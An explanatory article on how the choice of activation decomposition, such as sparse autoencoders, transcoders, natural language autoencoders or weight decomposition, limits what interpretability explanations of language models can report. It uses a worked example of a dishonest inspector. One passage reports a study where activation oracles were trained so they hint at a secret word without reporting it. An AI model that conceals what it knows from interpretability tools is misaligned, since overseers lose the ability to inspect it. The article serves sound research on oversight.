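# How the choice of activation decomposition limits what explanations of AI models can report

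## What is an activation decomposition, and how is an explanation built on it?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network while it works. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and uses the last of them to predict the next word. Nobody can read the lists directly, so researchers break each one into simpler parts and describe the parts in words. A rule for breaking up the lists is called an activation decomposition. Explanations describe only the parts this rule produces, so if it leaves a part out, merges it with another or mislabels it, the explanation will lack that part or distort it.

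### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it holds a list of numbers that its layers update in turn. The list for one token at one layer is an activation.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how information moves through them in terms that most later work has kept. Each token starts with a fixed list of numbers, its embedding. Every layer takes in the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running sum is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, and the layers between them, called MLP layers, transform each token's stream separately. All layers communicate through the residual stream, so anything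 an early layer computes for a later one must be stored there, and it stays there unless another layer removes it.

The stream has limited space, with hundreds of numbers (its dimensions) in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons, or individual computing units, as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. The individual numbers in the stream also have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every layer to match, and get identical behaviour from entirely different numbers.

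### Features as directions, and superposition

An activation is a list of n numbers, so it is also an arrow in n-dimensional space. Directions in that space may be more meaningful than the individual numbers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each feature, such as "this text is in French" or "a dog is present", by a direction. The activation is then the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength.

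Superposition means that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. In two dimensions, for example, only two arrows can be at right angles to each other. A model could still represent five features there, using arrows of length 1 that point from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, with 72 degrees between neighbours. If neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is the sum of their arrows. Reading feature 1 back by projecting that sum onto arrow 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1, because arrow 2 points partly in the same direction (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*). The extra 0.31 is interference.

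Interference between features can destroy information as well as distort readings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents three features as arrows at 120 degrees to one another. When only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative readings to zero gives the correct values. When two features are equally present, each reads at half its strength. When all three are equally present, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is present, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

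Packing features this tightly is therefore worthwhile only when each is absent most of the time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The team cautioned that it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. Real activation spaces do have far more room than a two-dimensional plane, though, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

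### Sparse autoencoders

Early work treated neurons as the parts and tried to describe each one, but many were hard to describe because they respond to several unrelated things. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Superposition would produce neurons like this. Shi and colleagues point out a milder possible cause. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, and no information is lost. In either case, the neuron is a poor unit of description. Bricken's group and, independently, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*,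 turned to learned dictionaries instead.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a dictionary of directions from a great many activations and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. One entry in the dictionary is a latent. (Much of the literature calls latents "features" too, which blurs the difference between what a model represents and what a dictionary has learned.) Write h for the activation. An encoder first computes how strongly each latent is active:

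z = f(W_enc h + b)

Here W_enc is a matrix with one row per latent, b is a list of offsets, and f is a function that sets negative values to zero. The result z holds one strength per latent, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

h' = Dz + c

Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and c is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

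L = ‖h − h'‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths in z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total strength of the latents. Each latent's direction is held to length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths, without changing the reconstruction. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the penalty, an SAE could reproduce activations without separating them into meaningful parts. A high λ gives sparser descriptions and a worse reconstruction. It also pushes the strengths of the active latents below their proper values, so newer designs often penalize the number of active latents instead of their total strength.

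Neither term refers to the features the model itself uses. Levine points out that an SAE may recover those features, or it may impose a new coordinate system that merely makes activations easier to describe. There is some evidence that latents at least don't just duplicate individual neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found that 82% of the latents it sampled had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

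A few measures describe a trained dictionary. Dictionary width is the number of latents, and L0 is the average number active on one token. The reconstruction error is whatever the rebuilt version leaves out, e = h − h'. Explained variance compares the size of that error with the natural spread of the activations:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − h'‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance. Nominal width can flatter a dictionary, since 65% of the latents in the widest one were never active over 10 million tokens.

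More recent public dictionaries are often smaller. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated widths of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, with L0 targets of 80 and 160. It also measured how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Raising L0 hardly changed explained variance but generally improved these predictions. Explained variance weights missing parts of the activation by their size, but a small part can matter a good deal to what the model does next.

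### From an activation to a sentence

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows the whole process. A model whose activations have only four numbers is given the sentence "The inspector approved the bridge from his desk". At the last word, the activation at one layer is h = (2.4, 1.8, 2.0, 1.0). The model represents three features here: bridges, at strength 3 along (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0); approval, at strength 2 along (0, 0, 1, 0); and dishonesty, at strength 1 along (0, 0, 0, 1). The analyst knows none of this and has an SAE of width 6. For simplicity, each encoder row equals its latent's direction, every offset in b is −0.2, and c is zero.

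| Latent | Direction | Direction · h | Strength in z | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 2.8 | bridges |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.8 | permits and certificates |
| 3 | (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0) | 0.0 | 0 | cookery |
| 4 | (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0 | court cases |
| 5 | (0, 0, 0, −1) | −1.0 | 0 | thank-you notes |
| 6 | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | −2.4 | 0 | birdsong |

The analyst's choice of layer and token can leave out information before the decomposition starts. If the model computes at the token "approved" that nobody had looked at the bridge, and stores that conclusion there, the activation at "desk" may not contain it.

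The reconstruction loses more information. Two latents are active, and the decoder returns h' = (2.24, 1.68, 1.8, 0), leaving an error of e = (0.16, 0.12, 0.2, 1.0). The reconstruction represents bridges and approval slightly too weakly and omits dishonesty entirely. Yet the squared length of e is 1.08 against 14 for h, so if the mean activation is zero, the reconstruction accounts for 92% of this activation. A seventh latent along the fourth axis would have cut the squared error from 1.08 to 0.12. But the number of latents was set in advance, and training places them where they lower the loss most across all the training text, so a rare or faint feature may never get one. Experiments are needed to find out what real dictionaries leave in the error.

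An SAE produces numbered latents without names, so the next step is to label them using examples of text that activates them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) run a model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they show a second language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens emphasised, and ask it for a short description. A scoring model then uses only that description to predict which other excerpts activate the latent. Human labelling is impractical at this scale, while the automated pipeline costs about $200 per million latents.

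A latent's label depends heavily on which excerpts the labelling model is shown. The texts that most strongly activate the latent Templeton and colleagues labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" nearly all mention the bridge, but the latent also responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges elsewhere. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the strongest excerpts are specific but miss the rest of the range, while labels written from excerpts across the whole range can become too broad to mean anything. In the invented case, suppose latent 2 reaches strengths near 9 on building permits and hygiene certificates, and near 2 on nods, handshakes and spoken consent. A labelling model shown only the strongest texts would write "permits and certificates", which is the wrong name for approval when the latent has strength 1.8 on a sentence containing no certificate.

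Other latents do not get good labels. Excerpts of 32 tokens are too short for a latent that responds to something spread across a long passage. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9b, 15% were never active in the 10-million-token sample, so there was no text to base a label on. The share fell to 5% with longer stretches of text. One latent in that model made it produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activated the latent followed no simple pattern, so a label based on those texts would describe it badly.

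Labeling methods still vary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest excerpts and five from each quarter of the activation range, and has two language models write labels and test each other's. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that the default labels on Neuronpedia, a public platform for looking up latents, come from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and that versions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also available. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, tests each label on ten random excerpts, two of the strongest, and two drawn with a preference for strong ones, so a label that fits only a latent's strongest texts can score well.

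The analyst ends up with a sentence like "At 'desk', the model represents bridges, and permits and certificates." This sentence omits how strongly each latent was active, and it also omits who approved what, because none of the labels covers that. If 80 or 300 latents were active instead of two, the analyst or a summarising program would also have to choose which ones to mention. An explainer is any person, program or model that turns activations or latents into statements in words, and its vocabulary is the set of things it can name. This analyst's vocabulary has six entries, none of which is dishonesty, so the analyst could not report dishonesty even after rereading the labels more carefully.

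### Tools that skip the dictionary

By 2026 researchers also had tools that turn an activation directly into text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) contrasts NLAs with SAEs, which limit an interpretation to a fixed set of latents, have unpredictable gaps in coverage and need a separate labelling step. The paper presents NLAs as a complement to existing techniques.

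Dictionaries are still used alongside these tools. Neuronpedia added NLAs and further SAEs at the same time (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*), and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a new SAE variant in June. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the team's priorities had shifted substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

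## Can an explanation contain more than the decomposition passes on?

On the bridge sentence, the analyst's six latents would have had the same strengths whether or not the model represented dishonesty, so even a cleverer analyst with the same six numbers could only have guessed. This is an example of a general limit that follows from the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. An explainer that sees only the decomposition's output cannot recover information about the model's activations that the output lacks. The limit is looser for several newer explainers, which see more than that output.

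### The data processing inequality

Call whatever the decomposition passes on for one activation its code, z. An SAE's code is its list of latent strengths. Let C be a concept, such as dishonesty, that an activation h may or may not represent, and let E be the explanation. If the explainer computes E from z alone, then

I(C; E) ≤ I(C; z) ≤ I(C; h)

The mutual information I(C; E) is the average number of bits by which an explanation E reduces uncertainty about a concept C. The explanation carries no more information about the concept than the code does, and the code carries no more than the activation. General knowledge does not remove this limit, because it can help an explainer interpret a code but not distinguish two cases with identical codes.

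Suppose that 100 of 1,000 activations represent C. The code flags 60 of them, never flags any of the other 900, and contains no other information about C. Among the 940 unflagged activations, the code therefore can't distinguish the 40 that represent C from the 900 that don't. An explainer that reads only this code and raises no false alarms can't report C for any of the 940, so it catches at most 60% of the cases. Guessing C for a random half of the unflagged activations would catch about 20 more but add about 450 false alarms. The uncertainty about C is 0.47 bits per activation, of which the code removes 0.23, and rewording the explanation can't remove the rest.

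The inequality limits what an explanation contains, but a reader with limited computing power may still find the explanation easier to use than its source, as Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. For example, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well a language model, Qwen3-8B, could judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from the text than when it read the text itself. The descriptions' only source of information about the writer was activations that the text had produced, but they put the clues into a form that the model could use.

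### Losing a concept and failing to name it

An explanation can miss a concept because the code has lost it, as in the 40 unflagged cases. This is the information limit. The naming limit applies when the code still carries the concept but no single part of the code represents it. Labels then miss the concept even if the reconstruction is perfect.

A small change to the bridge example shows this. Approval still lies along the third axis and dishonesty along the fourth, but the dictionary now has latent A along (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) and latent B along (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6), with no offsets. For honest approval at strength 2, A has strength 1.2 and B has 1.6. For approval at strength 2 with dishonesty at strength 1, A has 2.0 and B has 1.0. The two latents rebuild this part of the activation exactly in both cases. A and B are both active whenever someone approves, so a labelling model would probably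 call them "approval" and "consent". An explanation built from those labels would be the same for the honest inspector and the dishonest one.

Dishonesty can still be computed from the code, since 0.8A − 0.6B is 0 in the honest case and 1 in the dishonest one. A classifier trained on the code could therefore detect it, but a threshold on A alone could not, because honest approval at strength 4 gives A a strength of 2.4, which is higher than in the dishonest case.

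Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out when a latent can stand for a concept, which they treat as a set of examples. In a basic SAE, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can pick out a concept only if a flat boundary separates all the examples from everything else. Requiring several latents to be active together can pick out more concepts, because each latent can exclude different non-examples. But the latents together still cannot exclude a non-example inside the examples' convex hull (the smallest region without dents that contains them all), however many latents the dictionary has. These results cover which latents could exist, and training may not find them.

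Human language can also be the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues point out that a latent active on both tigers and cars has two meanings only relative to human vocabulary. Its examples might share a property that English has no word for. Absorption, in which a general latent stops activating on cases that a more specific latent covers, can also make labels miss a concept that the code still contains.

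### Three kinds of explainer

How much these limits restrict an explainer depends on its input and its training. Code readers receive only the decomposition's output. Label-trained explainers receive raw activations but learned to describe them from a dictionary's labels. Reconstruction-trained explainers learned by producing text from which another model can rebuild the activation.

An analyst with a list of labels is a code reader, and so is the predictive concept decoder in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Its encoder scores each activation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against 32,768 learned directions and passes on only the 16 highest scores per token. A second language model, the decoder, answers questions from those scores without receiving the activation itself. The encoder does not receive the question, so it cannot tailor what it passes on to the question.

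The inequality strictly limits this decoder, and in one experiment the loss was large. Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder could detect the harmful request in jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. On one type of jailbreak, removing the 16-score restriction more than tripled the detection rate, even though the decoder had never trained on unrestricted input. On another type, the restricted decoder received less information than a rival method that reads whole activations, but in a form it had learned to use, and it detected 50% of requests while that method and the other rivals stayed below 30%.

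The decoder can also overcome the naming limit, because it uses the scores rather than the labels and has learned what the scores predict. In one example, the question is whether Llama assumes that the user is a man, and the relevant directions have labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Someone reading those labels might not think of the user's gender.

A label-trained explainer has a looser bound because it computes E from h. The inequality gives only I(C; E) ≤ I(C; h), so a concept that the dictionary lost may still appear in the explanation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes five such explainers, which are language models fine-tuned on Neuronpedia's labels for SAE latents in Llama-3.1-8B. They could describe latents outside their training set and directions from other decompositions. What they can report is limited by how far this generalization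 goes. If every training example that contained dishonest approval had the label "approval", the explainer has learned to answer "approval" regardless of what else the activation contains.

Training can teach an explainer to omit something it can read. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned models to hint at a secret word without saying it. In the clearest case, an activation oracle trained on the original model recovered the word in 94% of tests, while oracles trained on activations from a model with the same secret recovered it in 35%. Simple classifiers could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to report it.

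Reconstruction-trained explainers, such as NLAs, produce text that is a code, so the inequality applies to anyone who reads it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the NLAs for three Claude models reproduce about 60–80% of the variance at a single layer in each model, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The naming limit also applies here, because a text can allow a good reconstruction without describing the activation truthfully. Denamganaï proves this with a thought experiment in which a fixed scheme swaps the words in every description, and the rebuilding model undoes the swap before it starts. The reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who gives the words their usual meanings now reads false statements.

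### Guessing from the input text

A code reader that also sees the input text can appear to violate the inequality. If T is the text, the bound becomes I(C; E) ≤ I(C; z, T), which can be much higher. Anyone who reads "The inspector approved the bridge from his desk" can suspect dishonesty, just as strongly whether or not the model represents it, so the suspicion is an inference about what a model would probably represent. This inference is most likely to be wrong when the model does something unexpected, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

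An explainer does not need to see the text to do this, because it can often reconstruct the text from the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods for turning activations into words on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a method that trains a model to answer questions about activations scored 64% on average, and Llama given only the text also scored 64%. Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into an untrained copy of the model, scored 38%. When the researchers rebuilt the text from activations at one layer and gave Llama the rebuilt text instead, it matched the trained method on most of the questions.

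They then taught the model under study facts about invented people, with invented countries and foods, which the explainer could not know. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact. In the reverse test, where only the explainer had learned the facts, it answered correctly in 12% to 50% of cases, depending on the method and the question. A faithful explainer would have scored zero, because the model under study did not have the answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) gives reconstruction of the input text as one reason activation oracles are hard to evaluate.

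Some explanations do pass a stricter test by changing when the same text is run through different models. Denamganaï observes that someone who knew all of a model's weights could compute its activations from the text, and so would learn nothing new from them. For everyone else, activations also carry information about the weights, such as a habit learned in fine-tuning, that can't be guessed from the text alone. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran this test on three fine-tuned copies of one model, each with its own secret word. The same NLA gave a different answer for each copy, although the text was the same, so it must have used information from the activations.

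### What each decomposition can name

SAEs are one choice among several, and each choice gives an explainer a different vocabulary.

| Decomposition | What a part is | What it can name | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | One computing unit | Whatever activates a single unit, such as French text | Features spread over several units |
| Output tokens (logit lens) | One token from the model's own list | Words towards which the activation points | Anything without its own token, and relations between things |
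| Probes | One direction per property | Properties that a researcher chose in advance | Everything nobody thought to test |
| SAEs | One learned latent | Recurring patterns in activations, once labelled | The reconstruction error, and concepts without a latent of their own |
| Transcoders | One latent in a sparse imitation of an MLP layer | Steps in that layer's computation | How attention moves information, and errors in the imitation |
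| Parameter decomposition | One small piece of the weights | Operations that the model uses on an input | Information that no named piece reads or writes |
| Free text (NLAs) | A phrase or sentence | In principle, anything that words can express | Details that do little to improve the reconstruction |

Being able to name something in a model does not show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing a neuron that detects French text raised prediction loss by 8% in a 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Probes have the same weakness, since they can easily read many properties of the input even from networks with random weights.

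The logit lens treats an activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the tokens the model would then be most likely to produce, often the top 30. It requires no training or labelling, but a list of tokens cannot express who approved what.

Transcoders describe a computation rather than only its result, as SAEs do. Researchers can replace a model's MLP layers with transcoders and trace how one latent contributes to another. Shi and colleagues recount one such study of addition, in which each sum had its own latent, so the account resembled a lookup table more than a method of adding. The replacement matches the original model exactly on a given prompt, but only because extra, unlabeled terms correct for the transcoders' errors. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

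Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a transcoder's account is hard to relate to the network because the transcoder is a different kind of function. Their method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming activation x points along v, then writes that amount along u. A remainder term makes up any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights. Training aims for only a few pieces to be necessary on any one input. It also aims to preserve the output when the unnecessary pieces are removed in any combination, including combinations that an adversary picks to do the most damage.

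Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Some of the resulting pieces span several attention heads, which most earlier work treated as separate units. One pair, for example, detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Shi and colleagues report that the number of pieces in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 when the total available ranged from half to four times the main setting, while transcoders used more latents whenever they had more. This suggests that the pieces depend less on the width the researcher chooses than transcoder latents do. However, the adversarial requirement is only partly met, because after 320 steps of search an adversary could still find supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal drastically changed the output.

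Larger models have been harder to decompose in this way. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each piece of the weights to a latent in an activation dictionary and train the pieces to reproduce the output of one weight matrix. They decomposed a single matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B. To test the pieces from Gemma-2-2B, they gave a language model four texts that activate one piece and a fifth that activates a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

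This link to activations makes the pieces easier to interpret, but it also makes them depend on a dictionary again. Whichever method produces the pieces, researchers still name them largely from the texts that activate them, as they do with latents, so the naming limit also applies to weights.

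## Which concepts does a dictionary name, and what changes as it widens?

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough when asked, and it can name tens of streets in many of them. But in the widest of their three dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model apparently represents many things that this dictionary has no latents for. A wider dictionary would probably name more boroughs, but it would also change some of the narrower one's entries.

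### Frequency and coverage

To check whether a concept had a latent, the team gave Claude a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Claude label them. A person then judged whether any label specifically identified the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one about those physicists, "especially" Feynman, just passed. The team examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data.

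Elements that the text mentions often almost always had latents, and elements that it rarely mentions did not. The threshold was roughly the same in all four categories. A concept had an even chance of a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of working latents, meaning those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. For the three dictionaries, this gives approximately:

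| Dictionary width | Share never active | Working latents | Frequency that gives an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | Once per 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | Once per 12 million tokens |

The widest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but it reaches concepts only about 12 times rarer.

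A concept ten times rarer again, mentioned once in 120 million tokens, would need about 120 million working latents for an even chance, and a concept a hundred times rarer would need about 1.2 billion. If 65% of latents stayed inactive, the dictionaries would need about 340 million and 3.4 billion latents in total, and the inactive share was still rising with width. Templeton and colleagues reason that if a concept must appear in the training text some fixed number of times for an SAE to learn it, the text needed grows in proportion to the number of latents. Compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of text. On that assumption, reaching concepts ten times rarer takes about 100 times as much compute, and a hundred times rarer takes about 10,000 times as much.

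The team speculates that the 1/N pattern comes from the statistics of language. By Zipf's law, the nth most common word in a large body of text is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If training assigns latents roughly in order of frequency, a dictionary with N working latents covers concepts down to about the Nth most common.

All of these concepts have single, unambiguous names. It is unclear how well the rule carries over to a concept like "approval given without an inspection", because we can't count its occurrences by searching for a word. A combination of latents may also represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

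Besides frequency, a concept's strength in the activations apparently affects whether it gets a latent, even among concepts that matter equally to the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the small 2019 model GPT-2 completes with "Mary". One of the model's attention heads uses both the answer (Mary) and the repeated name (John), and removing either one changes the output by about the same amount. The researchers trained SAEs of 1,024 to 8,192 latents on this head's activations. Up to 85% of names had a latent for their role as the answer, but at most 10% had one for their role as the repeated name. The answer names were slightly stronger in the activations, and when the researchers artificially weakened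 them, more latents for repeated names appeared.

### Rare features in synthetic data

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were present in each activation. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 target of 20, so a shortage of latents could not explain any failure. To imitate real text, they made some features as common as one activation in 16 and others as rare as one in 300,000. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of some latent (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0).

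All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps the same number of latents active on every input, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. With this frequency distribution, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all occurrences, so a dictionary can explain most of the variance while missing more than 90% of the features.

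In a second test, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so its drop to 43% comes from the uneven frequencies. The other three designs recovered almost nothing even then (one found 3 of 3,200 features), although they explained about 67% of the variance. The test leaves out the correlations and hierarchies found among real features, but it shows that adding latents may not be enough, because training may not put them where the rare features are.

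### Dictionaries for one domain

Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a dictionary's chance of naming a concept depends on how often the concept appears in the SAE's training text or in the model's, because the two texts were so similar. If it depends on the SAE's, researchers can make a dictionary more likely to name a rare concept by training the SAE on text where the concept is more common. A disease that appears once per billion tokens of general text might appear once per million tokens of medical text, and a dictionary with a million working latents trained on the medical text would have a fair chance of naming it.

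Medical dictionaries support this idea. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than general dictionaries of the same capacity from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis, thigh-bone injuries and the loss of taste. The researchers also list latents from a general dictionary, illustrated with medical text, including ones for the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an".

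The choice of training text can also matter for safety. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which dictionaries trained on general text lacked latents for a model's refusals, while dictionaries trained on chats had them. But someone has to choose the domain first, so this remedy works for concepts that researchers already suspect and know where to find, and gives little help with ones nobody has thought of.

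### Splitting

Some latents in a wider dictionary represent concepts that had no latent in a narrower one. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents near the "San Francisco" latent in their two wider dictionaries, with no counterpart in the narrowest. Other new latents subdivide an old one. The single "San Francisco" latent in the narrowest dictionary becomes two in the dictionary with 4 million latents and eleven in the one with 34 million, each for something more specific. This is called feature splitting, and it uses part of the added width on concepts that the narrower dictionary already covered.

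Splitting might follow distinctions that the model draws, but the training objective can also produce it without any. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data that form two clouds in 100 dimensions, each made of random scatter around a centre, with the centres on opposite sides of the origin. A dictionary of 1,000 latents pointing at random locations drawn from the clouds had a lower loss than a dictionary of two latents pointing at the centres, even though the data have only two true features, one for each cloud. This held at every sparsity penalty up to the point where the two-latent dictionary was active on fewer than 2% of points. Two latents can reconstruct only the centres, while 1,000 can also reconstruct some of the scatter. The comparison estimates the loss for an unlimited supply of data, so a longer training run would not restore the two-latent solution.

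Something similar happened in GPT-2 on the sentences about Mary and John. The same attention head uses whether the answer is the first or second of the two names, a property with only two values, but SAEs spread it over ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small group of sentences with no clear shared meaning, and the groups hardly overlapped. Latents from different training runs resembled one another more than chance would predict, so overfitting to random details does not fully explain the split.

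The naming limit applies here, because labels written for these latents one by one are unlikely to include "the answer is the first name". Makelov and colleagues point out that the SAE has not necessarily failed, since the sparsest description of the activations may not include this property. If so, the sparsest description is a poor basis for an explanation in words. Evidence that the split latents have different functions in the model would be a better defence of the SAE, but Shi and colleagues found no study that establishes this for the GPT-2 case.

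Splitting may also make a dictionary a less reliable substitute for the real activations. Among the dictionaries that He and colleagues trained on the attention layers of Qwen3-1.7B, those with 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less consistently than those with 16,000 at the same L0. The researchers suggest splitting as a possible cause.

### Hedging, and the choice of L0

Narrow dictionaries have a different problem: when two features tend to occur together and the dictionary has room for only one, training mixes some of the second feature into the first one's latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction term of the loss, which is lower when the latent reconstructs both features poorly than when it reconstructs only one well.

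One of their toy cases is easy to work through with the features from the bridge example. Suppose that approval and dishonesty lie at right angles, that each has strength 1 when present, and that dishonesty occurs only with approval. Approval occurs alone in 30% of activations and together with dishonesty in another 10%. The dictionary has a single latent, with a direction of length 1 at an angle θ from approval towards dishonesty, and its encoder row equals that direction. The average squared error is

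0.3 · sin²θ + 0.1 · (1 − sin 2θ)

The first term is the error on honest approvals, and the second is the error on dishonest ones. A latent that points exactly at approval (θ = 0) has an error of 0.100. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when θ is about 17 degrees. The latent's direction then has a component of 0.96 along approval and 0.29 along dishonesty.

This latent has strength 0.96 on honest approvals and 1.25 on dishonest ones. In real text, approval would vary in strength, so a labelling model would probably label the latent "approval", and a dishonest approval would look like a slightly emphatic honest one. The reconstruction errs in the other direction by adding 0.28 of dishonesty to every honest approval. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixed latent is active on the same inputs as a pure approval latent would be.

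Chanin and colleagues found that hedging also happens when two features occur together less often than chance would predict, but the latent then includes a negative amount of the second feature. If the two features are independent, the latent contains only the first.

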